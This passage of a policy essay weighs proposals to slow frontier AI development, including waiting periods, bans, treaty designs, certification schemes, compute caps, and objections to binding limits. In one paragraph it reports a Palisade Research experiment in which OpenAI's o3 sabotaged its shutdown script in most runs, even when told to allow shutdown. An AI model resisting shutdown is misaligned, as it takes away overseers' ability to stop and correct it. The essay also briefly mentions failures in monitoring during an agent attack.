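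Real cycles would not shrink to two days, since a large training run alone can occupy the chips for weeks. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports other factors that could slow development, including limited hardware and diminishing returns from research. But automation is already advanced enough for the rule to have some effect. Anthropic estimated that its systems did 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, with only high-level supervision, up from about 1 percent earlier in the year. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in its study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company set this threshold at twice the pace of progress before AI contributed much.

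The wait has a gap, though, because a company could still use models that have already completed it. Once one of those makes research a hundred times faster, the company could develop several more models before the wait for the first new one ended. None of these could help build its successor until its own wait ended, which would limit the chain reaction, but evaluators might have several powerful systems to study at once. Amodei's proposal lets a qualified agency extend the wait, and the agency might need to do so often.

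A rule based on counting days also doesn't limit how much more capable each model can be than the last. According to InfoCom, researchers including Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark proposed in October that governments limit how fast capabilities grow. That would address the danger more directly, but officials would need a reliable way to measure capability, which a 90-day rule doesn't require.

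### Would it protect the biggest companies?

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video startup Argil, called Amodei's essay the smartest version of a very dangerous idea. He thinks that regulating companies with armies of lawyers lets them write the rules and keep everyone else out. On this view, a statute would give the leading companies a legal form of the cartel that antitrust law forbids. China's state-run Global Times accused Amodei of seeking a "regulatory monopoly" for Washington. Anthropic made its proposals while preparing to go public, a tension that Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* also raised.

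The waiting period is a poor tool for that purpose. It would apply when a company trained a markedly more capable model, so it would mostly slow the leaders while smaller rivals caught up. A startup building video tools would probably never have to wait. Audits and embedded evaluators are different, because Google could bear their cost more easily than a newcomer that had just reached the frontier.

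The objection is stronger against the Sanders and Casar bill. If existing models stayed on sale during the pause, their makers would keep their customers while nobody could train a large new competitor. Afterwards, any challenger would need a charter. The sponsors can reply that the bill doesn't favor the incumbents, because they would need the same charters and face the threat of dissolution.

Le Pogam also complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but doesn't discuss aligning the officials who would hold a kill switch over it. An agency that can extend a company's wait could use this power to punish the company or help a rival. Congress could reduce the risk by setting a maximum extension, requiring the agency to publish its reasons and allowing appeals to a court, but each safeguard would also make it harder for the agency to hold back a dangerous model.

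### Would it hand the lead to China?

A US law would slow American companies and leave Chinese ones free to continue. Amodei rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

The effect of a 90-day wait depends on how much AI speeds up research. If each new model doubled the pace, the wait would lengthen a 90-day cycle to 135 days for American companies. A rival that kept up the faster pace would gain about four months on them every year, so a six-month lead would last a year and a half and a three-month lead nine months. Chinese developers might well be slower than such a rival, since they have fewer advanced chips.

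The danger is greater with a hundredfold speed-up. In six to 12 months, American companies could complete only two to four cycles under the rule. A Chinese developer that then reached the same level of automation and faced no waiting period could catch up in weeks, even allowing for training time. A national waiting period therefore provides about as much time as the lead lasts, and after that either a matching rule in China or an agreement is needed.

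Amodei wants to extend the American lead through tighter controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft, and measures to stop rivals from training systems on the outputs of American models. The commentator thezvi thinks the lead is even larger than Amodei suggests.

The Sanders and Casar pause would use up the lead faster, because American companies could not train any new frontier model until the department was ready, and a six-month lead would be gone in six months. The bill's sponsors also want export controls, but their main reply to this objection is the treaty campaigners' argument that nobody gains by winning such a race. If China's leaders disagreed, the bill would prevent only American companies from building superintelligence.

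### Is slowing down enough?

Casar answered Amodei's November essay within hours by calling again for a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control". Some people inside the industry agree. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking personally, who thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome on the current path.

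Amodei believes that companies can build AI safely if they have enough time. He wrote in September that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. The waiting period alone would add only 45 days per cycle, so it would take eight cycles, or about three years, to gain one year. The plan therefore depends more on the other rules, especially the safety thresholds. A company that could not meet a threshold would have to stop, so a strict enough threshold would work like a pause.

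Amodei has promised that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. But thezvi finds no explanation of why Amodei believes it can be, or how Anthropic would find out that it was wrong. This is the main weakness of his design. A slower schedule helps if researchers can solve the problem in the time they gain, but if they can't, it only postpones the harm. A ban does not depend on their success, but it would give up the medical and economic benefits Amodei expects, and Congress would have to keep it in force while the problem remained unsolved.

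### Prospects in the new Congress

Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce their bill, because it will expire when the current Congress ends in early January. They said in September that it should be a top priority if Democrats won both chambers, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Democrats have since won both, but not everyone who shares the sponsors' concerns has backed the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for a more measured approach.

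In November, Casar proposed a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, which he thinks some Republicans might support. Ten House members from both parties asked their leaders in September to speed up pending AI oversight bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. A House discussion draft would give the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation a permanent basis in law and set rules for frontier developers, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan.

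A narrow bill would bring Casar closer to Amodei, since both would restrict what AI systems may do to build their successors. They would still have to decide whether to prohibit such work or delay it, and they would have to write the definition that the September bill lacks. Then they would need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto. Trump told the United Nations in September that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in".

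## The case for many overlapping instruments

MIRI's treaty would depend on national laws, and an American waiting period would depend on China adopting a similar rule. Some scholars think governments should accept this dependence and, instead of looking for a single instrument, use many treaties, national laws, technical standards and voluntary agreements, with nobody in overall charge.

### Lessons from climate diplomacy

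The best-known version of this idea is in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011), by the political scientists Robert Keohane and David Victor. Diplomats had tried since the early 1990s to control greenhouse gases through one comprehensive UN process. Keohane and Victor observed that governments had meanwhile built a patchwork of UN agreements, clubs of large economies, development-bank programs and bilateral deals. They called this a regime complex, a loosely linked set of institutions on one subject with no hierarchy among them.

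Climate policy includes cutting emissions, adapting to damage, and helping poorer countries pay for their own cuts, and a government's interests differ across these problems. Governments also hesitate to sign a large bargain when they don't know what it will cost or whether others will keep it. Smaller agreements let willing governments start, and governments can revise one agreement without reopening the rest. Keohane and Victor thought a set of smaller agreements could work better than a gridlocked universal treaty, but they warned that poorly linked institutions could leave gaps or contradict each other.

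In 2023 three of OpenAI's founders proposed an agency for superintelligence modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and António Guterres backed the idea. Less than a year later, Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick argued in the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the search for a single body had faded. They divided AI governance into four jobs: building scientific understanding, setting standards, sharing the benefits of AI and protecting collective security. Some of these need every country to take part, while others suit a small coalition that can move quickly. Because treaties take so long, Klein and Patrick expected progress to begin with nonbinding declarations. They cited cyberspace as a warning, because discord among the major powers has left its governance extremely fragmented.

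Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) treat duplication as a strength in *Network architecture for global AI policy*. They want AI governance to work like the internet, where data can take another route when one connection fails. Several bodies would try different approaches to the same problem, so that when some fail, others can still work.

Both arguments work better for AI as a whole than for a limit on frontier development. Chatbots for children, hiring software and military drones raise different problems, and one agency would struggle to handle them all. A frontier limit is narrower and involves a few companies, most of them in one country. It may also be a bad subject for experiments. If one country's rules on hiring software fail, its neighbors can learn from the mistake, but if the treaty campaigners are right about superintelligence, there may be no second try. Kerry and colleagues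 themselves say that no broader consensus on guardrails for military AI is possible until the United States and China agree.

### What a central body gains and loses

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) uses the history of international institutions to examine the case for and against centralisation. It predates ChatGPT, and it compares governance structures in general but does not assess any particular limit on AI development.

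A central body can influence what other institutions do. After the World Trade Organization (WTO) opened in 1995, negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade restrictions because they feared conflicting with its rules. Environmental policy has no such central body. For decades, the ozone treaty encouraged the use of refrigerants that are potent greenhouse gases, and states addressed this contradiction only in 2016. An AI agency with the WTO's standing could stop one institution from promoting what another was trying to restrict.

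Taking part in one organization also takes fewer resources than taking part in many. Hundreds of environmental agreements have their own meetings and reporting requirements, and poorer countries struggle to keep up. Lawyers call this treaty congestion, and it is now happening with AI. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists a G7 summit in France, a summit in Washington, three overlapping UN meetings in Geneva and two sets of meetings in Shanghai, all between mid-June and late July.

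Large negotiations are slow. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts of 26 percent. In the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, 125 parties needed 91 months to agree on cuts of 38 percent. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. If a compute limit also took eight years to enter into force, and training methods kept tripling in efficiency each year, a training run at the limit would then achieve what would have required about 6,500 times as much compute when negotiators set it.

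The tariff talks also suggest that limits could be agreed faster with fewer parties. Although the later round covered much more ground, the number of parties must explain some of the delay. A limit between the United States and China would need only two parties.

A central body can also fall under the influence of the industries it deals with. Cihon and colleagues cite undue corporate influence in the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic, and note that a single organization gives lobbyists a single target. A central body may also fail to adapt, as the International Labour Organization did when it struggled to reform its rulemaking in the 1990s. If a flagship AI agency failed in public, governments might be unwilling to try again. But spreading authority doesn't keep powerful interests out, because a large company can afford to send people to every meeting and a small country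 often can't.

The choice between many members and strict rules may be the hardest. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement expected trouble in the US Senate, so they let each country write its own climate pledge and made few duties legally binding. That allowed one president to join without Senate approval and the next to leave. A frontier limit designed the same way would let each country choose its own compute threshold. Separate agreements can partly avoid this problem, because a government that rejects a whole package may still accept part of it.

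When several institutions cover the same subject, though, governments can pick the one that suits them, which is called forum shopping. Rich countries steered intellectual property away from the UN's trade and development body, first to the World Intellectual Property Organization and later to the WTO, over the protests of developing countries. Weaker players have used forum shopping too. Campaigners against landmines left a stalled UN forum and won a ban treaty in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it. If the same three countries stayed out of a ban on superintelligence, it would miss nearly every company it was meant to stop.

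Cihon and colleagues concluded that a well-designed central body could be better than a patchwork, but a badly designed one could be worse once established. Other scholars have looked for designs between a central body and a patchwork.

### A framework convention

A framework convention is a treaty that sets aims and creates institutions but leaves specific duties to later agreements, called protocols. Villalobos and Maas proposed one for AI in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, around the time the Council of Europe opened its own convention for signature in September 2024.

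The first step is a treaty that most states can accept. It states its aims and imposes broad duties, such as taking measures against a particular risk, which are binding even if vague. It also creates a secretariat and a regular conference of the members. In the second step, the conference negotiates protocols with more specific duties, and each member decides which to join. The United States and China, for example, might both accept a general duty to reduce the risks of advanced AI and later negotiate a protocol with a compute threshold and inspections.

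The second step can take more than 20 years. The Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement entered into force 11 and 22 years after the UN climate convention. Two protocols to the biodiversity convention took 10 and 21 years, although the main ozone protocol took only four months. Nele Matz-Lück, a legal scholar whose work Villalobos and Maas draw on, thinks states choose a framework convention when they are already deadlocked, so they should expect trouble with the protocols too.

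Villalobos and Maas therefore recommend a hybrid. The convention would set detailed duties wherever states already agree, and verification of compliance would start immediately. It would also list the protocols that members must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines, and could make access to markets or to the benefits of AI conditional on compliance. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste is such a hybrid, with detailed rules on shipping waste but none on who pays for damage. States adopted a liability protocol in 1999, but 25 years later too few had ratified it for it to take effect.

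The hybrid depends on states agreeing about something important at the start. Villalobos and Maas suggested, as one red line, a ban on highly advanced systems capable of longer-range planning. Companies have since begun selling AI agents, and Tanner and colleagues report that the UN's scientific panel estimates the agents' capacity for software tasks doubles every four to seven months. The suggested wording might now cover products in everyday use. If the United States and China accepted a strict limit at the outset, they would already have the core of MIRI's treaty. Otherwise, the limit would have to wait for a protocol that either could refuse to join.

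### Certifying countries

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed to use trade to spread national laws from one country to the next. Their scheme has four steps:

1. A group of states sets up an International AI Organization, which works with national regulators to write minimum standards.
2. Each country passes a law that meets the standards. The law might require licenses for training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, for the companies that carry them out and for data centers with more than 1,000 advanced chips.
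3. The organization examines the country's law and its ability to enforce it, then certifies the country. It does not certify companies.
4. Certified countries refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and refuse to sell those countries chips and other inputs.

If Japan were certified and a neighboring country were not, Japan would turn away a tractor whose steering software came from a developer in that country. Aviation already works similarly. China recognizes a foreign aircraft's safety certificate only if the requirements behind it were at least as strict as the international minimum.

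Punishing a violator usually takes a fresh political decision, and each government would rather leave the cost to others. Trager and colleagues suggest certifying a country only if its laws restrict trade with violators. A country that wanted to keep trading with a violator would then have to change its law and risk losing its certificate. The standards could also include a cap or a waiting period. National regulators would deal with the companies, so a developer would expose fewer secrets to foreign governments than under MIRI's draft.

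The scheme leaves out military AI, and customs officers can stop physical goods more easily than digital files. Trager and colleagues also acknowledge that if a key state left, others might follow. The American position makes this a serious problem. According to UN panel figures cited by Tanner and colleagues, the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15 percent. The threat of losing access to chips would work on most countries, but not on the United States, which designs them.

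The Netherlands and Taiwan could put more pressure on Washington, because American companies depend on Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese chip factories. In 2026, however, the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on technology supply chains, and Taiwan endorsed its principles. A coalition with the right members for a certification scheme is therefore forming, but the government leading it opposes international limits.

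### Why a race may need one number

Supporters of a single treaty reply that limits, unlike most things governments do together, are only as strong as the weakest one. If ten countries each fund AI safety research, everyone benefits from the total, but if each sets a compute cap, a developer who can work in any of them can choose the loosest. The economist Jack Hirshleifer compared problems of this kind to dikes around an island, where everyone's protection depends on the lowest dike. The most reckless developer also has the strongest reason to look for the country with the loosest cap.

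But a developer can't always choose. With national caps C₁, C₂ and so on, the largest run it can legally carry out is

max(C₁, C₂, …) if it can pick one country's rules

min(C₁, C₂, …) if every country's rules apply to it

Suppose three countries set caps of 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ FLOP. A developer that can move freely between them faces a limit of 10²⁷. If it buys chips from the first country, rents a data center in the second and sells to customers in the third, and each country makes its cap a condition of doing business, the limit is 10²⁴, a thousand times lower. Overlapping rules can therefore be stricter than a single compromise if the developer needs something from each country.

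Frontier companies depend on chips and machines from several countries, which supports the case for many overlapping instruments. But a government that has its own chips and doesn't care about foreign customers is much harder to constrain through other countries' rules, and a secret military project might not need customers at all.

Rivals also have to judge whether they are making equal sacrifices. If the United States imposed a 90-day wait between models and China capped training at 10²⁶ FLOP, neither could easily tell which was slowing down more. One number would let them compare their sacrifices. They might still choose different rules, but would first have to agree on how many days of waiting equal a given amount of compute.

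### What the existing bodies had done by late 2026

In 2020 Cihon and colleagues advised governments to watch whether the institutions dealing with AI contradicted one another, cooperated or filled gaps. By late 2026 many more institutions were dealing with AI.

The UN's 40-member scientific panel is the best argument for a specialized body. It released its first report on 1 July and warned that by the time evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). In September, two months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, the panel published a brief on it. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during the period examined, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. The panel identified failures in network isolation,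 credential handling, monitoring and response, as reported in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. Governments thus got a shared account of the incident without negotiating a treaty. But the co-chairs declined to make policy recommendations in the July report because they thought doing so would politicize the panel's evidence.

The panel's work feeds into the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, with nearly 170 states attending. According to *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, the states' statements offered very little on which forum should keep AI development from threatening peace or security. Their shared theme was access to the technology. In the consultations beforehand, governments ranked building their own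 capacity first, while most other groups put safety first.

Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, called agreement among all 193 members "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). She had urged smaller groups of countries not to wait (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*), though she was talking about protecting children, not limiting frontier development. The dialogue meets again in New York in May 2027, the only further session the General Assembly has authorized so far.

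The Council of Europe's convention shows that even a mild treaty can be slow to take effect. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from the Council's member states. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) reports that by September 2026, two years after the convention opened for signature, only the European Union had ratified it. The convention also exempts most private-sector activity, and most frontier development is private. In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, Hoxtell (2025) expects this exemption to limit the convention's effect.

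The summits moved faster but produced only promises. Trager and colleagues had hoped that a global summit would set milestones for their proposed certification body, including agreement on its structure within six months. When Britain hosted the first summit in November 2023, 28 countries commissioned a scientific report instead. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below a threshold, but each company would set its own threshold. In Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement. The G7 updated its voluntary reporting scheme for AI developers in May 2026, but its leaders did not mention the scheme in the texts they adopted in June.

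Competing organizations have also appeared. Villalobos and Maas had warned that the United States and its allies might build one set of rules, focused on model safety, while China built another with countries that felt excluded. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and expects to host in Shanghai. Pax Silica had 24 signatories by then, but it covers chips, minerals and supply chains and does not regulate model safety.

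None of these bodies has set a limit on frontier development, which remains the most important gap. They have hardly addressed the subject, so they have had little chance to contradict each other on it. In September Guterres drew attention to a call for states to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI crosses a capability threshold. Separate agreements can grow into a central body, as the tariff agreements that began in 1947 grew into the WTO, but that took almost half a century.

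Many governments would rather speed up AI. In June, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in favor of a pro-growth approach. That was 13 more countries than had signed the September declaration on human control.

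## The case against a binding limit

Some opponents of a binding limit on frontier AI think it would do more harm than good even if every country obeyed it. Others would welcome a limit that worked but expect governments to refuse it or cheat. Better inspections might win over people who doubt enforcement, but they would not persuade anyone who thinks faster progress is worth the risk. Politicians who rejected a slowdown in 2026 often made both arguments.

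### What Washington and Beijing rejected

Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September, and President Trump dismissed the idea the next day. "Whoever wins AI wins," Trump told reporters in Ireland, adding that critics were raising dangers that "won't happen" (Business Day, *Trump dismisses ‘very negative forces’ warning over AI risks*, 2026). On social media, he then alleged a "sick conspiracy" against AI and wrote that the government already had "tremendous criminal and regulatory power" over AI companies (NDTV Profit, *'Traitors, Beware': Trump Blasts AI Critics, Dismisses Anthropic CEO's Call For Slowdown*).

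The June export-control directive gives some support to the claim about existing powers, since Anthropic took two models offline to comply with it. But such powers restrain companies only when a president chooses to use them, and Trump called the fears about AI "a hoax".

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, wrote that a company frightened by its own unreleased models can slow down without anyone's permission, and that the threat of lawsuits gives it a reason to (*Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, The Straits Times). That threat works for ordinary damage but less well for the hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that Amodei warned of, because a court cannot collect more than a company has. One company's decision to slow down also doesn't stop its rivals.

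China's state-run Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). Its editorial objected to the essay's measures for preserving the American lead, such as chip controls, and complained that Amodei wanted to widen that lead before negotiating a joint slowdown, according to ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026).

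So the editorial rejected a slowdown on Amodei's terms, but not every limit. It warned that excluding China would make a loss of control over AI more likely. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun was vaguer, saying that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global governance, according to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026). On the day of the editorial, China's minister of state security called for stronger supervision of algorithms and computing infrastructure, according to 14ymedio's *China acusa a EE UU de librar una "guerra fría"*.

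Neither government had accepted a binding limit by early December, although Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" after meeting Xi Jinping in November.

### Would a treaty bind only the honest?

Trump's slogan has a fuller argument behind it, which Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, set out. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They disclose that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote their middle section, which covers the state of AI. Their argument has five premises:

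1. AI adds to a state's economic and military power, and the United States and China want incompatible world orders. The race comes from that political conflict, so an agreement about technology cannot end it.
2. American law would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not.
3. China is behind in advanced models and in the hardware to run them. If a treaty slowed everyone else while China carried on, China would catch up.
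4. Inspectors could not detect the cheating. One model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, with no change in anything an inspector could count.
5. Germany and the Soviet Union broke arms agreements, and the states that kept them gained little by it.

Dodge and Hochberg conclude that the United States should develop AI as fast as possible and deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and expertise. They cite estimates that Western control of these inputs could last five to ten years.

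The fourth premise is a good objection to a treaty on how states use AI, because a peaceful model and a military one can be the same file. A limit on training avoids that problem, since inspectors would count chips and operations without having to know what the model was for. Dodge and Hochberg reply that computing time cannot be inspected or capped either. Yet their own policy requires governments to track chips, including those already sold. To show how hard that is, they cite a Reuters review of Chinese tender documents that found at least 11 organizations seeking access to restricted American chips through cloud services.

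The United States and its allies don't need China's help to refuse to sell it chips, while a treaty needs inspectors inside China or very good intelligence about what happens there.

How good would the inspections have to be? Suppose the United States gains G if both countries stop, compared with racing, and loses L if it stops while China secretly continues. If q is the chance that China cheats without being caught in time, a treaty is better than a race when

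(1 − q) × G > q × L

Dodge and Hochberg in effect put q close to 1, so almost no gain would be large enough to justify signing. If inspections brought q down to 20 percent, the treaty would be worth signing unless the loss was more than four times the gain.

Whether inspectors would catch a violation also depends on its size. At the chip speeds and prices in MIRI's paper, 1,600 hidden H100 chips, worth about $50 million, would reach the paper's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in around a week, and inspectors might well miss them. But the same chips would take about two years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so a government that wanted to match the largest recent models quickly would have to hide a much bigger data center. Trial inspections could show what size of cluster goes unnoticed, which would be better evidence about q than the record of Soviet missiles.

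Supporters of a slowdown have also proposed a simpler check. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, published by AI Frontiers, suggests that the two countries give auditors comprehensive access to their major AI companies. Auditors could then see most of the work a slowdown is meant to cover, though not a secret government project.

The third premise is also uncertain. Dodge and Hochberg say that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, almost certainly trained its R1 model on the outputs of Western models. The Chinese government calls this common industry practice. If Chinese companies depend heavily on it, an American halt would slow them too, because they would have no better model to learn from. The pace of Chinese progress while American companies held back new models would show how much Chinese developers depend on American models.

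Treaty campaigners reply more broadly that racing makes sense only if the winner can control what it builds. Some of the evidence that this might not be possible is in Dodge and Hochberg's own article, which describes an experiment by Palisade Research. In 79 of 100 runs, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the script meant to shut it down. When explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in seven runs. Dodge and Hochberg take this as a sign that AI is developing a mind of its own, but they still recommend racing.

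The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, says that industry and national security figures use talk of an AI race to resist regulation. That motive is a reason to examine their claims about a race closely, but it doesn't make those claims false.

### Is non-proliferation the wrong model?

Many proposals for limiting AI borrow from the nuclear non-proliferation system, in which inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject the comparison in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They think the nuclear system works as an export cartel, which requires its members to control something nobody else can get. For nuclear weapons, that is plutonium or enriched uranium.

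AI's closest equivalent is the advanced chip. Horowitz and Kahn accept that a few companies dominate chip production but expect this to be temporary, partly because export controls give other countries a reason to make their own chips. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips a developer needs, and anyone can copy a finished model. Newer Chinese models support their point about copying. Qi quotes JPMorgan as saying that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, both free to download, came close to the American frontier in the summer of 2026.

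They see two further differences between nuclear technology and AI. Nuclear technology has one dominant strategic use, while AI has uses throughout the economy. A state with even a crude nuclear weapon has also crossed a clear line, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance, so no single level of ability would be the obvious place to stop.

These points are a strong argument against trying to keep existing models out of the wrong hands, but a weaker one against limiting the development of better models, because nobody can copy a model that hasn't been trained. Easy copying may be a reason to act before training, since recalling a downloaded model is close to impossible. Horowitz and Kahn also concede that superintelligence could give its creator a lasting advantage, which would make AI more like nuclear weapons, though they call superintelligence an ambiguous and unproven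 concept.

One of their preferred models for AI governance is the US Food and Drug Administration, which forbids companies to sell a new drug until the agency has approved it. An AI agency with the same power could block the release of a model, or its training if Congress wrote the law that way. Their argument therefore applies to only one kind of limit.

The case for limiting compute depends largely on whether developers need large numbers of advanced chips to reach the frontier. It would be very weak if a small company matched the best models on a modest cluster without copying their outputs. But as long as each advance needs a huge data center, chips remain a usable point of control, even though they are much easier to smuggle than nuclear reactors.

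### Has the moment for a treaty passed?

Leicht raises a political objection in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, accepting that many harms of advanced AI need an international answer but doubting that governments can create one before the technology arrives.

One argument against a binding limit is that countries have little incentive to agree to one. The United States can change what its own companies do through its own laws, so it wants little from other countries on AI regulation. Countries that depend on American chips would hesitate to join a Chinese plan. Middle-sized powers have neither the leverage nor the expertise to force an agreement. Verification makes agreement harder still, because a country would have to show a rival some of its most closely guarded technology.

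Governments also disagree about how much AI matters. Leicht cites an American rule that sorted countries into three tiers of access to advanced chips. The rule put India in the middle tier and split the European Union's members between tiers, yet neither India nor the EU fought hard over its place. Leicht takes that as evidence that their diplomats had not grasped what was at stake.

Even a perfect compromise might not last, because governments would change their minds about AI while negotiating it. The EU's AI Act began as technical market regulation. When AI became a major political issue, senior politicians reopened agreements their officials had already made, and the law almost failed.

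Leicht expects agreements to come after a shock and to be narrow. In 1922 the leading naval powers agreed to limit their fleets once Britain could no longer afford the arms race and the United States had little need for more ships. For AI, the trigger might be a major cyberattack or an engineered disease. Experts should therefore prepare short, separable proposals that leaders could adopt in a crisis meeting. Leicht warns that agreements made this way can be bad, as the Treaty of Versailles was.

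The attack on Hugging Face came after Leicht wrote. Within two months, heads of government were discussing control of AI and company leaders were asking for rules, but no state had adopted a limit. Supporters of a treaty can say that political will grew faster than Leicht expected. Leicht can answer that the attack did too little damage to change what governments want. Because Leicht's argument fits both outcomes, it is hard to test, although a binding agreement between the United States and China before any disaster would clearly count against it.

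Treaty campaigners object most to waiting, since governments that had lost control of a superintelligence might no longer be able to negotiate. Leicht also considers domestic law the easier route for the United States, so this argument offers little reason to oppose a national statute.

### What would a limit cost?

Unlike the objections about cheating, copying and timing, the economic objection would still apply if every country obeyed a limit, because the limit would delay new medicines, scientific discoveries and cheaper goods. Trump was arguing that Anthropic should stay in business when he said in June that "the good far outweighs the bad" (Quartz, 2026).

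The cost in lives could be large. Cancer kills about ten million people a year. If more capable AI would lead to treatments that prevented a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would cost a million lives. Now suppose that a one-year delay lowers the chance of human extinction by d. With eight billion people alive, the delay saves more lives than it costs, on average, if

d × 8 billion > 1 million

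A one-year delay that leads to a million deaths still saves more lives than it loses, on average, if it reduces the probability of extinction by more than 1 in 8,000. Someone who takes extinction seriously will consider that a small reduction. But if companies learn nothing useful about safety during the year, the risk stays the same and the million deaths bring no benefit. If the delay lets a more reckless developer take the lead, the risk rises. A permanent ban is harder to justify on these grounds than a short wait, because the losses continue every year while the benefit of each further year may shrink.

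The figure of a million is also a guess. People could keep using existing models under most of the proposed limits, and new drugs would still need clinical trials. Horowitz and Kahn suggest models slightly behind the frontier may be good enough for most business uses. If they are right, capping the frontier would cost the economy less than Trump fears, although it could cost the leading companies a lot. OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public, and Business Day points out that each new capability helps them justify more investment.

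Researchers could better estimate the harm of delay by comparing what hospitals and laboratories achieve with the newest models to what they achieve with models a year older. The benefit of delay is harder to measure. Anthropic's postponed training run offers a small test of that benefit, if the company shows what its safety researchers learned in the extra weeks.

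## Whether a written limit can keep up, and when it should end

Most numerical limits proposed so far apply to training compute, as a proxy for abilities that officials find much harder to measure, such as designing a pathogen or automating AI research. If the relationship between compute and ability changes after legislators write the law, the same limit will allow models with different abilities.

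### Why drafters count compute

A developer can work out a run's compute before starting it, either from the model and its data or from the chips. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the European Commission's research centre, reports that the two methods usually agree to within a factor of two. A cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the developer's code. Large runs are also expensive, so a high threshold exempts small companies.

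Models trained with more compute are reliably better at predicting the next word in a text. Compute predicts average scores across many tests less well, and performance on any single task poorly. An official who knows that a training run will use 10²⁵ FLOP can guess roughly how good the model will be overall, but not whether it will be able to hack into a bank's computer systems.

Because of this gap, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) advises regulators to use compute to pick out models for closer study, but not to base high-stakes decisions on it. The EU's AI Act mostly follows that approach. A compute cap doesn't, because it makes any training run above the limit illegal. It would therefore keep everyone from having a harmless model that, under the other approach, would only have needed some extra testing by its developer.

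Supporters of a cap reply that testing comes too late for the worst models. In *The Closing Window*, a paper from MIRI, Barnett (2026) points out that the best freely downloadable models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Once a dangerous model existed, a government could delete every copy and still be unable to prove to a rival that it had done so.

### What the count leaves out

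In 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4. GPT-5 performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute, according to *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 article by Anson Ho for the research group Epoch AI. A limit on training compute set between those two amounts would have blocked Grok 4 and permitted GPT-5. GPT-5 also used less training compute than OpenAI's earlier GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* explains that OpenAI had focused on post-training, the stages that follow the first large training run, and applied it to a smaller model.

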